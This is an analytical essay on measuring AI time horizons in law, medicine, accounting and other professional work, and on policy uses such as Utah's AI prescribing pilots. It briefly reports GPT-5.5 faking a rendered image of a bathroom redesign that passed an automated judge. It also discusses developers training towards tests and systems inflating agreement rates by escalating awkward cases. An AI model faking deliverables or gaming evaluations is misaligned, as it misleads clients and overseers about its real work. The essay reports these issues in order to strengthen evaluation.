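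That much error is still hard to believe, because true durations would then vary only about sevenfold between the 10th and 90th percentiles, instead of the fiftyfold that raters reported, in a set that includes both restaurant bills and leadership programmes. If the median error were a factor of two, the true slope would be about −0.5, roughly twice as steep as the measured one but still much flatter than in software. Noise therefore probably explains part of the difference. If it does, timing people on the same scenarios should produce a steeper curve.

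The text-only format could also matter. Models had to answer in 700 words or fewer, without files or colleagues to consult. A rater may have estimated a week for the leadership programme because a real one takes meetings, drafts and budget negotiations, but the model only had to write an outline. Mertens and colleagues point out that a word limit should hurt long tasks most, which would make the curve steeper, but they found that 84% of answers were under 600 words, so the limit seldom constrained them. However, the format removes much of what makes a long project difficult. If this is the explanation, the curve should steepen when models have to produce the whole programme from the company's own files.

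Lenient raters would flatten the curve of success rate against task length if they missed more faults in long tasks than in short ones. A restaurant bill takes a minute to check, and when one model's answer overcharged for a shared plate of calamari, the rater noted factual errors. Raters have no such quick check for a leadership programme that hasn't started. If this explanation is right, experts grading with detailed rubrics would lower the success rate more on long tasks than on short ones.

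The study has some evidence against simple carelessness, since the slope is almost the same for raters who passed every attention check as for those who failed one. The curve also doesn't steepen at stricter standards. But neither result rules out faults that a rater could find only by doing much of the work.

Finally, long professional tasks may really fail differently from long software tasks. Mertens and colleagues describe a simple model in which a task consists of steps that depend on one another, and the first fatal mistake makes the whole task fail. Suppose the number of these steps grows in proportion to T^γ, where T is the task's length, and σ measures how much the number of steps an AI can complete varies between attempts. The slope is −γ/σ. It is steep if longer tasks have many more dependent steps, and flat if they mostly have more independent parts or if success depends mainly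 on things other than length.

Debugging a complex program involves many dependent steps, but in a leadership programme with sections on selection, coaching and cost, a weak coaching section doesn't invalidate the others. If this difference explains the flat curve, the curve should stay flat even with timed tasks, full files and strict grading. Work with long chains of dependent steps, such as keeping a company's books for a year, should also have a steeper curve than work made up of separate pieces of advice.

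Computer and mathematical jobs have a slope of −0.29, almost the same as the average for all jobs. If the nature of the work fully explained the flatness, their slope should be closer to METR's. This suggests that the method accounts for a good part of the flatness, though the comparison is imperfect because O*NET's tasks for these jobs include things like training staff to use a new system.

A fairly small experiment could separate the explanations by taking about 100 of the MIT scenarios and changing one thing at a time. Researchers would first replace the estimated times with measured ones, then have experts regrade the same answers with rubrics, and finally give the models real files and ask for the complete product. The change in slope at each stage would show how much that feature of the study matters.

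### Real freelance projects also have a flat curve

The Remote Labor Index avoids two of these problems. The nonprofit Center for AI Safety and the data company Scale built it from 240 projects that freelancers had completed for pay, such as architectural plans, animated advertisements and data analysis. Agents get the client's brief and files and must deliver finished work. According to Scale Labs' *Remote Labor Index (RLI)*, the projects took the freelancers a median of 11.5 hours and a mean of 28.9. Three evaluators decide by majority whether a reasonable client would accept the AI's work as at least as good as the freelancer's.

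Fable 5 has the highest score on the leaderboard, 15.8%, followed by Opus 4.8 with 8.3% and GPT-5.5 with 6.3%. The best agent at launch scored 2.5%. The leaderboard has no results for newer models such as GPT-6.2 Astra.

The Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation* reports that the models' success rate doesn't fall as tasks take humans longer, and may even rise slightly, so it gives no time horizons. The models still can't do some jobs that are quick for a professional, such as transcribing music, but they finish some coding and digital art jobs that would take a person hours.

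This is good evidence that a flat curve isn't just a result of short text answers or casual raters. The times are also better than the MIT study's because the freelancers who did the work reported them, though nobody measured them independently. Low scores make a slope harder to detect, but Fable 5's roughly 38 accepted projects are enough to estimate it to within about 0.6. A flat result therefore rules out a slope of −2, but not one of −0.27.

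The main complication is the mix of projects. If music transcription is short and very hard for AI while data analysis is long and fairly easy, the combined curve can be flat even if longer projects are harder within each kind of work. The index also leaves out work that involves talking to clients, and it has more design and video than law or medicine. Its reported 94.4% agreement between evaluators is less impressive than it looks because almost every project fails. Two people who each passed 2.5% of projects at random would agree 95% of the time.

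The project also shows how much a lenient grader can inflate results. The Center for AI Safety built an automated judge and calibrated it on older models, whose combined pass rate from human evaluators was 3.3%. The judge then passed 17.9% of GPT-5.5's projects, nearly three times the share that human evaluators passed. In one project, GPT-5.5 had used an image generator to fake a picture of a redesigned bathroom. Its 3D model was crude and untextured, which a judge could discover only by opening the file.

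### METR's comparison across fields

METR had already found that human time is not always a good guide to difficulty. Its 2025 comparison of fields used nine existing benchmarks rather than new tests. In software, mathematics contests and science questions, the best models of the time had horizons of about 50 to 200 minutes or more. Horizons for using a computer through its screen were 40 to 100 times shorter but grew at a similar rate. The horizon for Tesla's self-driving software grew much more slowly, doubling about every 20 months.

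Video understanding had no usable horizon. Gemini 1.5 Pro answered 81.7% of questions correctly on videos of under two minutes and 67.4% on videos of 30 to 60 minutes. If that trend continued, its accuracy would not fall to 50% until videos were more than 1,000 minutes long. But a question about a long film can depend on one short scene, so a longer video may not mean more work. On SWE-Lancer, a benchmark of paid programming jobs, the price of a job also did not predict whether OpenAI's o1 could do it, even though the work was software.

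METR set a minimum slope for cases like these. It left a benchmark out of its main analysis if, for more than half of the models, the log-odds fell by less than 0.25 per doubling of task length. The MIT slope of 0.27 per tenfold increase is 0.08 per doubling, about a third of that minimum.

Where METR had only an overall score for a benchmark, it couldn't estimate a slope, so it assumed the average from its software suite. The earlier rough calculation for PhysicianBench also borrowed its slope, and gave a horizon of 53 minutes if every task takes half an hour. With the MIT slope, the horizon would be more than 32 hours. An overall score alone is therefore not enough to calculate a horizon in a new field.

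### Horizons from everyday use

Records of how people use AI offer another way to estimate horizons. *The Anthropic Economic Index report* (Appel, Massenkoff and colleagues, 2026) analysed a million conversations from Claude.ai, Anthropic's chat product, and a million exchanges through its API, which businesses use to build Claude into their own software. The data come from November 2025, when Claude Sonnet 4.5 was the main model. Claude itself estimated how long each request would take a person and judged whether it had succeeded.

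Through the API, success fell from around 60% on tasks of less than an hour to about 45% on tasks of five hours or more, crossing 50% at 3.5 hours. On Claude.ai, success fell much more slowly, and a straight line extended through the data reaches 50% at about 19 hours. METR's software horizon for Sonnet 4.5 was about two hours.

These figures and METR's measure different things. People choose what to bring to Claude and may avoid tasks they expect it to fail, which would make the horizon look longer. On Claude.ai they can also break a large job into steps and correct mistakes, so the 19-hour figure partly reflects their own work. The API data have a different weakness, because each record is a single request and reply, sometimes from the middle of a longer exchange. Appel and colleagues also warn that a better model might show no improvement on this measure if people give it harder work.

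Users' skill also matters. In a follow-up using data from February 2026, Anthropic (2026) found that people who had signed up at least six months earlier succeeded about five percentage points more often than newer users. The gap was still about four points after accounting for task, model, country and type of use. Experienced users may have learned to write better requests, or people who got poor results may have stopped using Claude. Because the line for Claude.ai is so shallow, a four-point difference could probably move the 50% point by several hours. The 19 hours is therefore better understood as a description of how people and Claude work together than as a limit on what Claude can do alone.

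### Software has a flat stretch too

Even in software, a given increase in the horizon doesn't always mean the same amount of progress. Drew Nguyen and Fithian refitted METR's data without assuming that difficulty rises steadily with the logarithm of human time. It does rise fairly steadily, except in the flat stretch between two and 30 minutes mentioned earlier. Going from a three-minute horizon to a 30-minute one was therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to five hours, although both are tenfold increases. Their curves also predicted results on tasks left out of the fitting better than a version of METR's standard curve did.

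Legal or medical tasks may not have a flat stretch at the same task lengths, but a suite that covers only a narrow range of lengths, like the diagnostic cases described earlier, could easily fall inside one. Nguyen and Fithian also warn that the curve could flatten or steepen beyond the longest tasks now available, so a steady slope up to 30 hours may not continue for tasks that take a month.

They recommend publishing two charts with any set of horizons. One plots each task's difficulty for AI against its human time, so that readers can see any ranges where longer tasks are no harder. The other shows successive models' chance of success on tasks of fixed lengths, such as 15 minutes, one hour and four hours. If the lines for different lengths lie close together, a task's length is little help in predicting whether the models can do it.

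### When should a horizon be reported?

A builder should report a 50% horizon only if success clearly falls as human time rises in that kind of work. METR's minimum slope, equivalent to a fall of 0.83 in the log-odds of success for each tenfold increase in task length, is a reasonable test. The builder has to estimate the slope from the suite's own results, not from software tasks. The 50% point should also lie within the range of task lengths on which people were timed, and it should change little if a different group of competent graders scores the work.

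The suite of 120 tasks budgeted earlier would be large enough to check the slope. If the true slope were as flat as in the MIT study, 120 tasks would be enough to estimate it to within about 0.45, which is just precise enough to show that it falls short of METR's minimum. A slope of −2 would be easy to distinguish from a flat one. Checking law, medicine, accounting and sales separately would take about 120 tasks for each.

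If the slope is too flat, the builder should publish the whole curve and the success rates at a few fixed lengths, with their margins of error and the standard the work had to meet. For the MIT data, "63% on one-hour tasks and 57% on ten-hour tasks, at a minimally sufficient standard" is informative, while "a 100-hour horizon" would lead most readers to badly overestimate the models. Where there are enough tasks, each kind of work should have its own curve, because a flat average can hide steep curves within each kind.

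Accounting is probably the most promising of the four fields for a conventional horizon, because its tasks often have long chains of dependent steps and experts largely agree on how to score them. The MIT slope for business and financial jobs is flat, but that job family includes many occupations besides accounting, and the scenarios didn't involve reconciling ledgers. For short clinical decisions, success rates at fixed task lengths would be more useful than a horizon, even if the slope were steep.

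## What could policymakers do with such measurements?

Policymakers could use a professional task suite to spot jobs that AI may soon change, decide which licensed tasks it may do, choose products for public agencies and forecast AI progress. A 50% horizon can help with early warning and forecasting, because both depend mainly on the trend. It is a poor basis for licensing, which depends on how often a system fails at one particular task. Utah has gone furthest in tying permission to measured performance, by allowing lighter supervision of AI systems that agree with doctors often enough.

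| Use | What it needs from a suite | Is a 50% horizon enough? | Official use so far |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Early warning for labour policy | Tasks weighted by working time and tested every few months | For a first alarm, where success clearly falls with task length | Plans to collect data on jobs |
| Rules for licensed tasks | Hundreds of cases of one task, with serious errors counted separately | No | Utah tests AI on live prescriptions |
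| Public procurement | The agency's own tasks, with costs and review time | Only for a shortlist | None apparent |
| Forecasts of AI progress | The same tasks and grading from year to year | Yes, under the same condition as early warning | Reports that use software horizons |

### Early warning for jobs

The main advantage of capability measures is that they give policymakers lead time. Suppose a model reaches a 50% horizon of four hours in accounting. With the slope from the earlier worked example, its horizon would have to grow about 30-fold before it succeeded on 95% of four-hour tasks. That would take about a year and a half if the horizon doubled every 3.6 months, and almost three years if it doubled every seven. If the first measurement were wrong by a factor of two, the date would move by only one doubling time, which is 3.6 months in the first case and seven in the second.

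Where success barely falls with task length, an agency should track success rates instead. Mertens and colleagues estimate that models' failure rate on the text-based tasks in their study halves every 2.2 to 2.8 years. They argue that such gradual progress gives governments time to adapt but affects more kinds of work. They consider their projections to 2030 a fast scenario because progress could slow.

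An alarm also has to account for how much time workers spend on each task. By the usual method, AI could speed up 44% of massage therapists' tasks, such as keeping treatment records. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues estimate that these tasks take up only 16% of the therapists' working time. They also note that government reports, including one by US Senate committee staff in 2025, have discussed the older rankings, which ignore time.

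Official plans rely mostly on employment data. The White House's *America's AI Action Plan* (2025) called for a research hub in the Labor Department to study AI's effects on work, partly through scenario planning. In November 2025, Senators Josh Hawley and Mark Warner proposed a bill that would make large companies report layoffs and other job changes caused by AI. Because such reports would cover only changes employers have already made, a task suite could add evidence of what employers may soon be able to do with AI.

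### Did AI's legal skills predict what happened to lawyers?

Zhang and colleagues compared a model's scores in different areas of Harvey's Legal Agent Benchmark with the hours that large US law firms billed in those areas. The model did relatively well in patent and tax work, where hours had fallen since 2019. Much of the gap between growing and shrinking areas had opened by 2022, before generative AI was widely available, so the fall in hours doesn't by itself show that AI was taking the work. The correlation between the model's scores and the change in hours from 2022 to 2025 was −0.36, and the researchers found no systematic sign that demand fell faster in areas where AI is stronger.

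This doesn't rule out a link. With only nine areas of law, a correlation of −0.36 is compatible with a true value from about −0.8 to +0.4. Deal cycles and interest rates also affect billed hours. The ranking of areas also depends on the benchmark. A test of contract review ranked commercial leases ahead of intellectual property licences, roughly the reverse of the order in Harvey's benchmark.

The clearest change the study found was in the courts. The share of federal civil cases with a self-represented party, excluding prisoners' petitions, rose from 11.6% in fiscal year 2022 to 16.8% in 2025, after staying between 9.5% and 12.1% for almost two decades. The rise was especially large in civil rights cases, where people without a lawyer have to write their own complaint. This fits the idea that AI has made drafting easier, although the timing alone can't prove it. Revenue at the 100 largest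 law firms grew by 13% in 2025, while billed hours at the 50 with available data rose by 0.1%.

An early-warning system that tracked only lawyers' jobs would have missed the extra work for courts. Its threshold for model performance might also have been too high. The best models still fail about three-quarters of the tasks in Harvey's benchmark, but someone who can't afford a lawyer may find a flawed draft better than none.

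*The missing quadrant in responses to AI* (Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan, 2026) argues that the pace of AI's effects will depend more on human and organisational change than on capability. Lawyers' employment is consistent with this so far. Companies' own legal departments employed 28.7% of privately employed lawyers in 2019 and 29.0% in 2024, so companies don't seem to have used AI to bring much more legal work in-house.

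But those employment figures stop in 2024, and the study came out in November 2026. A government that waits for such data may learn about a change two years late. A reasonable compromise is to use capability measurements to choose which occupations to monitor, but to wait for evidence that firms are changing before paying for retraining or extra unemployment benefits. If models began to pass most of the tasks that fill an accountant's week, for example, a labour department could survey accounting firms every quarter about their use of AI and their hiring of juniors. If this turned out to be a false alarm, the government would have paid only for a few surveys.

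### Utah's test for AI prescribers

A licensing rule has to specify a task and an acceptable failure rate, and a 50% horizon provides neither. The table shows three hypothetical systems that have the same two-hour horizon and differ only in how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. The slopes are ones discussed earlier.

| Fall in log-odds per tenfold increase in length | 50% horizon | Success on a five-minute task |
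| --- | --- | --- |
| 0.27, as in the MIT study | 2 hours | 59% |
| 2, as in the worked example | 2 hours | 94% |
| 4 | 2 hours | 99.6% |

Only the last system would meet a 99% standard. That figure would still be an average over many kinds of five-minute task, so the system could be bad at the kind that requires a licence.

Utah measures the licensed task directly. Its Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy can relax a state rule for one company's product for up to a year, with up to two one-year extensions, if the relevant profession's regulator agrees. In October 2026, it added a pilot in which an AI system from Nolla Health issues first prescriptions for acne. The system can choose only from approved treatments applied to the skin.

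Supervision loosens in stages. According to ASCO AI in Oncology's *Utah Pilot Tests AI-Issued Initial Prescriptions* (2026), a doctor approves every prescription for the first 100 patients. For the 500 patients in the second stage, the system prescribes by itself and a doctor reviews its decisions daily. After that, doctors check a weekly sample. The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Frequently Asked Questions* gives a slower schedule of reviews, weekly and then monthly. It also says full review can end only if the system agrees with doctors at least 95% of the time and never misses a "hard stop", a condition such as pregnancy that requires it to block the request or hand the patient to a human.

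The standard is higher for Legion Health, whose system renews existing prescriptions for drugs such as antidepressants. The Utah Department of Commerce requires more than 98% agreement on the first 250 requests, which a doctor reviews before the prescription goes out. It requires more than 99% on the next 1,000, which are reviewed afterwards.

These samples are large enough to catch a mediocre system but too small to measure rare harm. A system whose true rate of agreement with doctors is 97% has about a 13% chance of passing the first Legion stage. A system that made no dangerous mistakes in all 1,250 requests could still have a true rate of about one in 400.

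High agreement can also be misleading if most requests are easy. If a doctor would refuse only four of the first 250 requests, a system that approved everything would score 98.4% and pass. Utah's *Draft Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, Doctronic, LLC* (2026), for an earlier renewal pilot, deals with this by requiring separate agreement rates for approvals and refusals.

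Doctors and AI can also agree because they lack the same information. The state's *Policy Memorandum* (2026) considers whether Doctronic's system should need access to the health record held by the patient's usual doctor. Without that record, the AI and the reviewing doctor are both low-context workers. If an old kidney problem appears only in the record, both may approve a drug that the patient's usual doctor would stop.

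The Utah Medical Licensing Board (2026) called for the Doctronic pilot's immediate suspension, warning that patients who keep renewing a drug without an assessment could stay on an outdated treatment for months or years. A high agreement rate wouldn't reveal this problem, because each renewal might look correct by itself. Utah limits the number of renewals before a patient must see a clinician, which should reduce the risk.

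The board also complained that the state hadn't consulted it. The state kept the pilot running because doctors were still approving every renewal, as News From The States reports. The state had received no reports of serious safety incidents by then, although outside testers had found possible weaknesses when users try to trick the system. A working group from the board now reviews new proposals.

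The office has since tightened one of Doctronic's tests. At first, the pilot could move to lighter review after 250 prescriptions in total, but now each group of drugs needs 250 of its own, so good results on blood pressure pills no longer count towards antidepressants.

Evidence gathered before a pilot needs the same scrutiny. KSL's *AI technology set to transform drug prescription renewals in Utah* reports that Doctronic gave regulators a comparison in which its treatment plans matched doctors' in 99.2% of 500 urgent care cases. The company supplied the figure itself, and planning urgent care is a different task from deciding whether to renew a long-term prescription.

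A task suite could be most useful at this point, before any patient is involved. If one request in 500 involves a dangerous combination of drugs, 1,250 live requests will include only two or three such cases. A suite could include 300 invented ones. A system that caught all 300 would probably miss fewer than 1% of similar cases, provided the invented patients were realistic. The live pilot would then test whether the system also handles ordinary patients well.

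Utah's approach suits narrow tasks on which doctors mostly agree. A 98% threshold for legal memos would exclude almost everyone, because expert graders disagree with one another much more than 2% of the time. Utah can also waive only its own rules, not federal ones, as Sara Gerke, a law professor quoted by ASCO AI in Oncology, points out. She asks whether the acne system is a medical device that needs federal review. Associated Press' *Is AI ready to refill prescriptions?* (2026) reports that the Food and Drug Administration has signalled that it doesn't plan to intervene in the renewal pilot.

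### Buying AI for public agencies

A public agency needs to know what a finished piece of work costs, including the human time spent checking and redoing it. Suppose a task takes $400 of staff time. An AI attempt costs $10, a review costs $50, and a person redoes every failed attempt from scratch. At a 50% success rate, the average cost is $260, and the system saves money if it succeeds more than 15% of the time.

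A system that fails half the time can be a good purchase if its failures are easy to spot. But if reviewers miss one failure in ten, 5% of the finished work will be wrong, which may be tolerable for internal summaries but not for decisions about people's benefits. A suite used for procurement should therefore record how often the AI passes, how long reviewers take, and how many faults they miss.

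Small differences in score shouldn't decide a contract. On Harvey's benchmark, for example, Muse Ember scored within the margin of error of the leader, Gemini 4 Argon. An agency that bought the top scorer might pay almost 90 times as much for no real improvement.

The agency could use a shared suite to shortlist three or four products, then test them on a few dozen of its own past cases, with its own staff grading the results blind. The contract should require a new test whenever the supplier changes the model, because a year later employees may be using a different model from the one that won the tender.

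### Forecasting AI progress

Forecasting is the use closest to METR's original purpose, and the one official bodies have already adopted horizons for. The *International AI Safety Report* (2026), which an international group of experts writes for governments, uses METR's horizons to describe the progress of AI agents. The UK AI Security Institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report* (2025) used the institute's own measurements to estimate that the length of cybersecurity tasks models could complete was doubling roughly every eight months. The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation has mostly reported test scores instead, as in its 2025 comparison of the Chinese company DeepSeek's models with American ones.

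These reports inform governments without triggering any rule, and the time horizons in them cover technical work. Measuring horizons for other professional work would help show whether progress in software carries over to other fields. If the horizon in law were four hours, it would reach 40 hours in about a year if it doubled every 3.6 months, or in just under two years if it doubled every seven months. A second measurement a year later would show which rate was closer.

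For this use, consistent grading matters more than exactly where graders set the bar. If graders are equally strict every year, setting the bar too high or too low may shift the whole trend line without changing its slope much. But graders who become stricter as models improve could hide real progress. A builder who replaces a saturated suite should therefore run several models on both the old and new suites and publish both sets of results side by side.

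### Who should build and hold the suite?

| Owner | Main advantage | Main problem |
| --- | --- | --- |
| AI developer | Money and early access to models | It grades its own products and could train on the tasks |
| Data vendor | A large network of experts | It sells training data to the companies it tests |
| Professional body | Authority over what counts as good work | Its members may lose income to AI |
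| Statistical agency | Independence, continuity and experience with confidential data | It may be slow and lack experts in AI |

This research already has conflicts of interest. Zhang and colleagues, whose employer publishes legal benchmarks, say they would reach the same conclusion about legal AI's capabilities from independent benchmarks alone. Open Philanthropy and an unnamed technology company funded the MIT study. Professional bodies aren't neutral either, as the dispute over Medicare's surveyed times shows. A medical association could set the pass mark for AI to protect patients, its members' incomes or both.

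No single owner avoids all these problems, so it makes sense to divide the work. A statistical agency could own the suite and choose tasks to match how people spend their working time. A professional body could propose the grading rules, and a panel that includes clients or patients could approve them. Vendors could recruit the experts and write tasks under a contract that bars them from selling the same material for training. An independent evaluator would then run the models on the tasks. Utah already separates some of these roles. Companies there can propose safety benchmarks, but the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy and the regulator must approve them, and outside auditors check the results.

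Building 120 tasks in each of the four fields would cost about $7.2 million under the budget given earlier, excluding recruitment, management and legal advice. Having experts grade one new model in all four fields would add about $1.35 million. That is more than most professional bodies could easily spend every year, but it is a small sum for a national government. Developers could pay a fee for each test, provided they couldn't choose the evaluator or block publication.

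### When developers train towards the test

If high scores help developers win contracts or lead to looser supervision of their models, developers will train models on similar tasks. Much of this training could make the models better at real work, but scores may rise faster than ability at work the suite leaves out. For example, a model trained on thousands of fictional month-end closes might learn where test-writers tend to hide errors, which would help little with a real company's books.

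Keeping the tasks secret only partly prevents this, because a developer can buy similar ones from the same vendors, sometimes written by the same experts. A better check is to have different people write new tasks every year and compare scores on the old and new ones. With 120 old tasks and 30 new ones, a drop in score would have to be about 20 percentage points to stand out from chance, while with 120 new ones, 13 points would be enough. Even a drop that large might only mean that the new tasks are harder.

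Live cases are harder to train for because nobody knows in advance what the next patient will ask. But a company can raise its agreement rate by escalating every awkward case to a doctor. A system that escalated 40% of requests and got the rest right would have an excellent agreement rate but save doctors much less time than that rate suggests. Utah requires companies in its acne and physical therapy pilots to report how often their systems escalate. A regulator should publish the escalation rate next to the agreement rate.
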